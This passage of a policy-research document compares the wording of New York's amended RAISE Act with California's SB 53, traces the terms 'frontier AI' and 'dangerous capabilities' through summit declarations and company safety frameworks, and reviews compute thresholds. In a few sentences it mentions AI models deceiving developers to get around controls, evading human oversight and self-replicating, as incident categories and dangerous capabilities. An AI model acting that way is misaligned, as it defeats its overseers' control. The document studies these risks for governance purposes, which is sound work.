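| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on compute | Over $500 million annual revenue | As in SB 53 | Copied |
| Level of harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | As in SB 53 | Copied |
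| Safety document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" | As in SB 53 | Copied, opening sentence altered |
| Report on each new model | None | Required | As in SB 53 | Copied |
| Release of unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban | Dropped |
| Meaning of "incident" | Includes events that raise the risk of harm | Mostly events that cause harm | As in SB 53 | Copied |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Kept |
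| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Altered |
| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Included | None | Not copied |
| Limit to models in New York | Yes | None | Yes | Kept |

All 12 of California's definitions reappear in New York's amended act, with changes only to numerals and cross-references. Of the 14 definitions in the passed bill, only that of "person" survives word for word. For example, the passed bill's definition of AI used the older wording about "human-defined objectives", while the amended act combines "engineered or machine-based" with "explicit or implicit objectives", the pairing described earlier as a sign of descent from California.

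The next table measures containment by counting how many of the distinct three-word sequences in each of four passages of the amended act also appear in the matching provision of each parent text. The counts ignore punctuation, treat "seventy-two" as one word, and leave out the figures that California repeats in brackets after written-out amounts.

| Passage in the amended act | Found in SB 53 | Found in RAISE as passed |
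|---|---|---|
| Definition of "large frontier developer" | 23 of 23 (100%) | 2 of 23 (9%) |
| Opening sentence on the safety framework | 34 of 41 (83%) | 2 of 41 (5%) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 19 of 48 (40%) | 15 of 48 (31%) |
| Clause on duties under other laws | 36 of 40 (90%) | 39 of 40 (98%) |

New York's framework sentence differs from California's in two places. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The list of topics, about 195 words long, is identical apart from a hyphen and the cross-references. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". That is a fair description of their purpose, since both versions of the RAISE Act make developers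 publish a safety plan, but hardly any of the original wording is left.

The sentence on incidents draws on two sources. It starts with 21 consecutive words from SB 53, up to "the office", and then gives New York's own deadline, which starts when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A 50 percent cut-off would have rejected each source on its own, although together they account for 34 of the sentence's 48 runs of words.

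New York kept its reporting deadline but narrowed the set of incidents it applies to. The passed bill required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act requires a report of stolen weights only if death or bodily injury results. One of the act's four kinds of reportable incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

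The penalty clause also combines text from both states. Its list of violations and its $1 million limit for a first violation come from California. The higher limit for repeat violations comes from New York, and it has been three times the first limit since the bill was introduced: 5 and 15 percent of compute costs in the introduced bill, $10 million and $30 million in the passed bill, and $1 million and $3 million now. New York also copied California's restriction of these penalties to large frontier developers, although both laws place some duties on every frontier developer.

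### Leftovers from other texts

Some of the copied passages fit New York badly. The findings at the start of S 8828 list "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI and declare that New York is "leading the world" in AI, as California's findings do for California. Each of New York's ten findings has a counterpart among California's sixteen.

An outdated cross-reference is a better clue. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests by citing the section that contains the duty. New York's drafters moved the duty from the transparency section, 1421, to the reporting section, 1422, but the exemption still cites section 1421. This is the same kind of leftover as the stray "covered entity" in the Lawyers' Committee's template.

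The rules on oversight have no counterpart in either parent text. They require a large developer to file a disclosure statement every two years, name its principal owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. The passage on ownership refers to "such owner", a term the act never defines, and to "the time of registration", although developers file a disclosure statement and do not register. The drafters may have adapted the passage from an existing New York law on registering another kind of business. Comparing it with the state's other statutes could identify the source.

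### From spending to revenue

The amendments changed the definition of "large developer," which determines which companies must publish a framework. The passed bill covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. The amended act covers frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The compute threshold of 10^26 operations stayed the same.

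A start-up that has spent $300 million on training and earns $50 million a year would have been a large developer under the passed bill. Under the amended act, it has to publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The passed bill also generally counted a model as frontier only if its training compute cost more than $100 million. The amended act has no such condition, so a company with $5 billion in revenue that crosses the compute threshold for $80 million is now covered but would not have been under the passed bill. MultiState considers the difference small in practice, because both versions cover the most advanced developers.

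The amended act also leaves out models made by *distillation*, training a smaller model on a larger one's output. A person who had seen the governor's proposal complained that this "let China off the hook", referring to companies such as DeepSeek. The bill as passed put duties only on large developers, so it would have covered such a company only if the company had also spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. A firm that cheaply distilled a single model would have been exempt under both versions.

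The expert working group on frontier models that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024 had doubts about thresholds of this kind. Its final report, published in June 2025, included a "caution against the use of customary developer-level metrics" that ignore how the AI industry works, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. Three business groups quoted the passage against SB 53's revenue test, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the state Assembly. On this point, the bill New York's legislature passed was closer to the working group's advice than either state's current law.

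### Back to SB 1047 and the working group

The clause on duties under other laws matches both SB 53 and New York's earlier bill because those two texts already shared it. New York's bill contained the 49-word sentence when Gounardes introduced it, in the version printed on 27 March 2025 as New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). SB 53 has the same sentence with "act" in place of "article". The March bill also defines its protocol as "documented technical and organizational protocols", the same words SB 53 uses to define a framework, and the two definitions of "model weight" share 16 consecutive words.

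New York's March bill cannot have taken these passages from a law that Newsom signed in September. They could come from an earlier draft of SB 53 or from a common source, most likely SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and companies sent detailed letters about SB 1047 before it was vetoed. Aligning the March bill with the final text of SB 1047 would test this. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a second analysis of SB 53, names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. If one of these groups also advised Bores or Gounardes, it could have brought the wording to New York.

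SB 53 and RAISE were much more alike in the summer of 2025 than their final texts suggest. According to the Assembly analysis, amendments published on 5 September renamed SB 53's "safety and security protocols", the term New York was using, as "frontier AI frameworks". They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. This version became law three weeks later, and it was the one Hochul proposed for New York. Borrowing the August text would have given New York the lower revenue threshold and the higher maximum penalty.

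The September amendments also changed how much detail the framework required. The business groups thanked legislators for this change but still opposed the bill. New York's addition of "in detail" therefore probably restores part of what California had removed.

New York's bill had also lost provisions by then. The introduced version required yearly audits and protected employees who reported risks, but legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists them among the 2026 amendment's deletions, apparently because it used the March version as its baseline. Anyone who relied on the alert would attribute to the governor two deletions that legislators had already made.

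The working group's influence is harder to see in the wording. According to the Assembly analysis, SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations", and in the bill's findings the Legislature praises the group's principles before listing several points about evidence, transparency and incident reporting. If those points paraphrase the report, the RAISE Act now does too, without credit, because New York's drafters copied most of them and left out the two findings that mention the group or its report.

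### Who asked for the rewrite

Because S 8828 lists Gounardes as its sponsor, someone with only the official record would probably conclude, wrongly, that he chose California's text to replace his own repealed article.

Issie Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* (2025) reported otherwise, citing two people who had reviewed Hochul's redline. They said it replaced all of RAISE with SB 53's language, with minimal changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* gave the same account from people who had reviewed the document, though its sources may overlap with Lapowsky's. Hochul's spokesperson declined to discuss the details. Neither outlet published the redline, but the final text fits their descriptions so well that the basic claim is hard to doubt.

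Reporting also separates the governor's edits from the legislature's. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, "handle" in place of "approach", the word "detail" and the new office among the gains that legislators negotiated. We can add the final act's $3 million limit for repeat violations, because Lapowsky reported that the redline capped fines at $1 million. The official texts show that these provisions differ from California's, but not that Hochul first proposed California's version and then gave way.

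Two other edits give the regulator more power, and no published account attributes them to anyone. California lets a large developer set its own schedule for reporting internal risks instead of reporting every three months, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule. California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets before passing reports on, while New York's "may consider" them.

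Some evidence supports the veto threat. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's position as "Take it or leave it", and MultiState also describes a reported threat to veto the bill unless the legislature accepted California's text. Cooley cites a public document, the memo Hochul issued when she signed the bill, which made her approval conditional on the later amendments. The memo proves that she set a condition, but not that she would otherwise have vetoed the bill.

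The evidence on whether company lobbying influenced the governor is mixed. Axios reports that AI companies had urged New York to follow SB 53 more closely, which is what she then proposed. Lapowsky reports that a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent over $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of the redline, a political committee funded by the same firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. One source's "gut reaction" was that the committee had "scared" Hochul. But Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, and her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. According to Lapowsky's sources, the local industry group Tech:NYC preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's. No published document shows that the governor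 acted because the companies asked.

The federal government was also putting pressure on state AI laws at the time. In the week of Lapowsky's report, President Trump said he would sign an order to create "One Rulebook" for AI. The resulting order set up a task force to litigate against state AI laws and tied some federal funding to how states enforce theirs, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Matching state laws may be easier to defend than differing ones, and some people had proposed SB 53 as a national standard. Hochul, however, presented the RAISE Act as a response to federal inaction. The timing is consistent with federal influence on her choice of SB 53 as the base text but does not establish it.

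### Finding the next descendants

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. By the time Hochul signed RAISE, legislators in Michigan and elsewhere had introduced similar bills. Illinois's SB 315 is another 2026 bill to test for text reused from either law.

Such a test has to distinguish two very similar sources, and a similarity score for the whole bill will not do it. A bill copied from New York's amended act would also match SB 53 closely. The places where the two laws differ are more useful:

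| Place in the bill | Taken from California | Taken from New York |
|---|---|---|
| Framework duty | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", and how it "handles" each topic |
| Access to reports on internal use | Staff with a "specific need to know" | Staff "authorized to know" |
| Findings on AI's benefits | "Climate science" | "Climate modeling" |
| Whistleblower chapter | Present | Absent |

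The 72-hour deadline is a weaker marker, because legislators might choose it independently or take it from RAISE as first passed. A bill that pairs the deadline with the phrase "knowledge distillation" or a ban on releasing unsafe models probably drew on the June 2025 text, which is no longer in New York's code. Drafters can also combine the two laws, so a researcher should compare the texts clause by clause and expect some sentences to have more than one source.

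## Tracing "frontier AI" and "dangerous capabilities" into summit declarations and company policies

Summit declarations and company policies rarely contain long passages from earlier texts, so the methods that work for bills find little in them. Researchers can still trace a single term, but this is weaker evidence because people can arrive at the same term independently and mean different things by it.

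A researcher starts by finding the earliest uses of the term and checking what it described in each. The researcher then copies out every definition with its date and compares the definitions part by part, because two documents can define the same term differently. A chart of how often the term appears should also include competing terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists several. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered "dual-use foundation models", the EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and California's vetoed SB 1047 applied to "covered models". All three terms address the same problem as "frontier model", but a search for "frontier" would miss their definitions. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, collected 101 definitions of 69 such terms.

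### Did OpenAI coin "frontier AI"?

For a Making Science Public post on the phrase "frontier AI", Brigitte Nerlich first checked the Oxford English Dictionary. It had no entry for the phrase, but it listed "frontier" as an adjective for pioneering technology, with a first example from 1955 about guided missiles. She then searched the news database Nexis from 2006 onwards. Hundreds of the hits were phrases like "the final frontier", and "frontier AI" began to appear only around 2018, often in Chinese news sources.

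In the China Daily article from March 2018, the science minister, Wan Gang, promised research on "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" describes the issues there, not the AI, and Wan was probably speaking Chinese, so a translator may have chosen the word. A month later CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading on "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Nerlich found only nine results in Scopus, a database of academic articles, and the earliest was a 2019 article by Chinese authors on AI in medicine. These writers used "frontier" to mean new or advanced, not to name a class of models or to suggest that the technology was dangerous because it was at the frontier.

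So OpenAI did not coin the phrase. Jack Stilgoe may have meant the newer sense, a class of very capable models that need special rules, but the evidence about its origin is thinner. Nerlich's account skips from 2019 to July 2023, and the newer sense probably developed in between. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that the July white paper by Anderljung and colleagues gave the first proper definition, but he understood that people had used the term earlier. OpenAI staff were a minority of the paper's authors, although OpenAI also published it on its own website. OpenAI therefore helped spread the newer sense, but Nerlich's search does not show that it was the first to use it. Settling the question would require searching company blogs, research papers and hearing transcripts from 2020 to mid-2023, and separating "frontier" as a description of research from "frontier models" as a category.

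### One term, two families of definition

*Concepts in advanced AI governance* sorts definitions of frontier models by whether they rely on training compute, on how a model compares with others, or on dangerous capabilities. Leaving compute aside, the definitions that lead to the summits look like this:

| Text | What it covers | Compared with other models? | Danger required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, 6 July 2023 | Highly capable foundation models | No | Yes |
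| GovAI article, 10 July 2023 | Highly capable foundation models | No | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July 2023 | Large-scale machine-learning models | Must exceed the most advanced | No |
| UK taskforce, September 2023 | Highly capable foundation models | No | Yes |
| UK summit briefing, 2023 | General-purpose models | Must match or exceed "today's" best | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | General-purpose models and some narrow AI | Must match or exceed "today's" best | Only for narrow AI |
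| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose models or systems | Must match or exceed the best | No |

The British government therefore switched families in the roughly two months between its taskforce announcement and its summit texts. Counting the phrase "frontier AI" in British documents that autumn would show a steady rise but would not reveal the change.

The definition the companies signed probably comes from the British briefing or a document that copied it, even though the Bletchley declaration was more recent than the briefing and far better known. The company text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shares a run of 16 words with the briefing, from "that can perform" to "present in". It shares no run longer than seven words with the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and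 it lacks the declaration's clause on "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

A specialised tool for designing proteins could count as frontier AI under the Bletchley wording if it could cause harm, but it falls outside the Seoul commitments. The Seoul text also replaced "today's most advanced models" with "the most advanced models". A reader could take "today's" to mean November 2023, so that any model matching the best of that date would permanently count as frontier AI. Without the word, the threshold rises as models improve.

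*Concepts in advanced AI governance* criticises definitions that shift over time because regulators would have to keep updating their rules, and a model could leave the category while still being able to cause serious harm. The review mentions that Elizabeth Seger and others preferred the term "highly capable foundation models". A definition based on dangerous capabilities avoids this shifting, but regulators then need tests that can identify or predict those capabilities, and the review considers how to build such tests an open question.

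### "Dangerous capabilities" and its substitutes

"Dangerous capabilities" is harder to date because it is ordinary English. People could apply it to a missile or a virus, so finding its earliest use in a newspaper database would not help much. Finding when the phrase became a category that developers were supposed to test for would be more useful.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, argued that developers should run "dangerous capability evaluations" to find out what harm a model could do, and separate "alignment evaluations" to find out whether it was inclined to do it. Markus Anderljung was a co-author, and the white paper he led appeared six weeks later with "dangerous capabilities" in its definition of frontier AI. The simplest explanation for the shared phrase is that some authors worked on both papers.

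Lists of dangerous capabilities are often easier to trace than the phrase itself. Shevlane and colleagues named nine, starting with cyber-offence, deception, and persuasion and manipulation, and ending with situational awareness and self-proliferation. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* lists the same nine as critical capabilities, in the same order but with some reworded, and then adds censorship and surveillance. Because the order is arbitrary, nine items in the same order are good evidence of borrowing, even though no long run of words matches.

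The phrase entered a government-brokered text in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the commitments seven companies made that month included sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities". After that, officials mostly kept the idea but used other words. The executive order describes models that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security". The Bletchley Declaration mentions "potentially harmful capabilities" once. Ministers at Seoul wrote about capabilities that "could pose severe risks".

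The examples in each text show what officials kept of the idea:

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Disinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI article, July 2023 | Chemical | Yes | Yes | "evading human control" |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | No | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | "issues of control" |
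| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Chemical and biological | No | No | "evade human oversight" |

The executive order lists three of GovAI's four examples in the same sequence. Weapons and hacking would be on any security official's list, so those two are weak evidence of borrowing. A clause about AI evading human control is less expected in an American executive order, so it is stronger evidence of a link to the research literature on AI risk. It doesn't show that GovAI's article was the source, because many researchers were writing about the same danger.

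The Seoul ministers used a much more distinctive phrase when they warned about "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. ARC Evals, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR, had used the same phrase in 2023 for a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Diplomats are unlikely to have come up with those words independently, but they could have got them from an AI safety institute, a company or an adviser rather than directly from ARC Evals, since people who test models had widely adopted the phrase by then.

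### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The table counts each use of "frontier", including in the titles of other documents, and each use of "dangerous". The texts of the three Seoul documents that governments signed come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Text | Signatories | "Frontier" | "Dangerous" | "Severe risks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
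| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies | 12 | 0 | 2 |

The ministers' statement from Seoul uses "frontier" 13 times, more often than the Bletchley Declaration, issued six months earlier, does. All 13 uses are in its section on safety or its closing section. The leaders' declaration from Seoul hardly uses the word. The leaders spread their attention over safety, innovation and inclusivity, and left frontier risks to the ministers and companies.

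Exact searches can also miss matches in a short text. On the Australian page, the leaders' declaration appears to spell "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I in many places, including one of its two uses of "frontier AI". A search for the full phrase would find only the other use, in the title of the company commitments.

Official summaries are another source of error. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". In the statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. Tracing the press release instead of the statement would record a firmer promise than the ministers made.

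The Paris statement of February 2025 uses neither term. Its title refers to "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and Business Standard (2025) reports that the summit emphasised inequality, support for developing countries and a human-centric, rights-based approach. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, although both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul.

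The number of signatories rose again in New Delhi in February 2026. Bhavsar (2026), *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Free Press Journal), counts 88 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and lists themes such as democratising AI resources, economic growth and social empowerment. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration is nonbinding and avoids mentioning that a handful of economies and companies hold the means to build frontier models. The word "frontier" still appeared at the summit in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate pair of voluntary pledges described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

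The change in vocabulary probably has a lot to do with which countries attended and which hosted. Countries with no company near the frontier have less reason to focus a declaration on frontier AI, and France and India both wanted summits about how AI could benefit more people. The counts can't distinguish these explanations from a loss of interest in severe risks.

Drafts could help, and New Delhi is a rare case in which one is available. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials sent to member states on 10 February, with a warning about passing it on. Its first sentence, about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity, is the same as in the final version, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), so negotiators had settled the opening by then. Any passage that differs between the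 two texts must have changed in the eleven days before the final version came out on 21 February.

### How the wording moved between governments and companies

At Seoul, the companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. Three of them already had similar frameworks. Anthropic had issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. Each policy sets capability levels and ties safeguards to them. The Seoul commitments have much the same structure. Companies must set thresholds for intolerable risk, check whether a model is close to them, explain their safeguards and, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. The dates suggest that governments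 took a practice a few companies had started and asked the others to adopt it.

It is unclear who wrote the commitments. AGORA classes them as a document proposed by a private company, but its summary describes them as an announcement on behalf of the British and Korean governments. AGORA's copy, saved in September 2024, lists 16 signatory organisations, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page shows that officials had added more by February 2025.

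Part of the text has a clearer origin. Before the new promises, the companies affirm a list of eight existing "best practices", which match the eight White House commitments from 2023 one for one and in the same order:

| White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test models internally and externally | Same, for "severe and novel threats" |
| Share information with companies and governments | "work toward information sharing" |
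| Protect unreleased model weights | Same |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | Same |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Same |
| Report capabilities and limitations | Same |
| Research societal risks, including bias and privacy | Research societal risks of "frontier AI models and systems" |
| Use AI on "society's greatest challenges" | Use it on "the world's greatest challenges" |

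Nine of the 16 Seoul signatories had already made the White House commitments, so the British and Korean document repeated their own earlier promises. The UK government more or less acknowledges this common origin in its press release, which mentions the US commitments as existing ones.

Later versions of the company policies also changed their terms. In 2023, Anthropic described models at its second safety level as showing early signs of dangerous capabilities. Its October 2024 policy is organised around "Capability Thresholds". Google DeepMind has used "Critical Capability Levels" from the start. OpenAI's 2023 framework was about "catastrophic risk", and its April 2025 version is about "severe harm". The two terms cover harm on a similar scale. Both versions include hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and both include deaths and injuries, of "many" people in 2023 and of thousands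 in 2025. Searching only for "catastrophic" would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI had turned to lesser harms. The larger change is that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in 2025. Disinformation is also the example from GovAI's list that the executive order and the Seoul ministers left out.

The companies may have picked up "severe" at Seoul, but it is at least as likely that they and the summit drew on a common source. The white paper had used "severe risks" ten months earlier, and Google DeepMind's framework referred to "severe harm" just before the summit. The word "framework" can be traced further. The Frontier Model Forum published reports on how to implement the frameworks promised at Seoul, as Wang and colleagues note, and California legislators added the word to SB 53 when they amended it in September 2025. No published document shows who suggested it.

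### Does the term favour industry?

Critics' main objection to "frontier AI" is that the term directs attention to risks from a few future models and away from harm that ordinary systems already cause. This objection doesn't depend on who coined the term. Noel Sharkey, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued before the Bletchley summit that there was no evidence of an existential threat. He pointed to systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour. Stilgoe and others held a separate event on subjects such as workers' rights, justice and climate.

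Nerlich adds that the word means both pioneering and dangerous. This is convenient for companies, which can use it to describe their products as the most advanced in the world while presenting themselves as responsible. The definitions that compare models also make the leading companies' products the standard for everyone else. The UK government's text on safety testing from the Bletchley summit names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, alongside the governments that met to discuss testing.

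There are good arguments against the view that the term "frontier AI" favours the leading developers. Anderljung and colleagues used it to argue for regulating those developers, which most companies would not welcome. The Bletchley Declaration gives them "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the state laws that use the term put their heaviest duties on the largest firms. A narrow category also spares small companies from rules meant for the biggest models. The declaration also mentions fairness, bias and privacy.

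But its agenda for future work is entirely about "frontier AI risk", while the passage on fairness, bias and privacy only affirms that these matters need addressing. The comparison between the White House and Seoul lists also supports the critics. The 2023 White House commitment on societal risks included "avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy", and the Seoul version drops those words. The Seoul list is shorter throughout, so the drafters may have cut them for brevity, but that doesn't explain why they added "frontier" to the same item, which narrowed the promise from AI systems in general to the most advanced ones. The Seoul commitments end with a statement that all their references to models concern "frontier AI models or systems only". The comparison is better evidence for the critics than the claim about OpenAI, although it doesn't show that any company asked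 for the changes.

### Adopting the words and keeping the promise

The White House commitments also show that the presence of a term is a poor guide to coverage. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and named examples such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model. Tracing "frontier" would show a deletion, but the new wording covers more models, because a company well behind OpenAI could release its best model yet and still have fallen outside the July version.

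Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had done what they promised. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, and used public documents up to the end of 2024 to score whether 16 companies had met each one. The exact wording kept the test close to the commitments but was often too vague to score. For example, the companies had "commit[ted] generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The researchers counted this as met if a company named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, authority over risks, or both. Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole group then settled the rest.

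The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 percent. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it already had a commercial reason to do. Under the study's rules, only OpenAI and Anthropic counted as having shared non-public information with the government. No company had supported initiatives to help citizens understand AI.

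The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined in September averaged less than 45. Signing early may not explain the gap, because six of the first seven were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, the same as several later signatories. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

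The lowest average score was for protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives it as 17 percent and its results section as 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be closer, because the paper also reports that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and that none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average can't be above 21 percent.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. The scores can also be too high. Marking AI-generated content got the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

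A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed anything either, since a company may have been testing its models before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that about six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report listing what they did to meet each part and whether they would have done it anyway.

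## Tracing compute thresholds

A law's compute threshold can change tenfold while the words around it stay the same. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047, which covered any model whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". (A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation on numbers that can have decimals, and an integer operation is one on whole numbers.) The quoted phrase has 12 words, counting "floating-point" as one, so an exact copy would score 24 on the Smith-Waterman scale described earlier. A copy that changed only the threshold, to 10^25, would still score 21.

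A similarity search can just as easily miss a shared threshold when the wording differs. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, proposed a rule for models "trained with >10^26 operations". SB 1047 uses the same threshold, but the two phrases share almost no wording, so the search would rank Alstott's far below the altered copy.

Searching for the number is hard because people write it in many ways, including 10^26, 1e26, "10 to the 26th" and "100 septillion". Plain text copied from a web page or PDF often loses the raised digits and turns 10^26 into "1026". Beneath a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, excerpts from other websites give the EU's figure as "1025", and one has "1025 years old". KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, gets the unit wrong. It describes the American threshold as operations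 "per second", which measures a computer's speed rather than the total work done in training.

A researcher should search for every way of writing a threshold, convert the figures to one notation, and record the unit, the kinds of training that count towards the total, and any other conditions. A search for "10^26" alone would miss "three times 10^25", which SB 1047 used for modified models.

### The clauses and their status

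| Text | Date | Trigger | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, general models | 30 October 2023 | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, biological models | 30 October 2023 | "using primarily biological sequence data", and more than 10^23 operations of either kind | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
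| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 13 June 2024 | Total training computation "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25" | In force |
| SB 1047, final version | September 2024 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", costing over $100 million | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | More than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 27 March 2026 | As in SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

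*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reprints the threshold clauses of the order and SB 1047, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) reprints the EU's. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add a revenue test for their strictest duties. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Illinois's SB 315 and a draft federal bill use the same compute figure, and Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI statute.

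The thresholds also have different legal effects. In the order, 10^26 was a placeholder that determined which companies had to report to the government until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. California adopted the White House's temporary figure, which is still law there although the order is no longer in force.

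### Who proposed a compute trigger

Among the proposals that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the earliest with a figure is from 19 April 2023. That day Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, which does much of its research for the US government, testified to a Senate subcommittee on military cybersecurity. He suggested using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). Biden's order later relied on the same law.

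Matheny proposed a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. Pistillo and colleagues list it as 10^27 operations, which makes it look ten times the order's threshold of 10^26. The testimony does not define the unit, but "bit operations" may mean the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each value. If so, 10^27 bit operations would equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers, much closer to the order's threshold.

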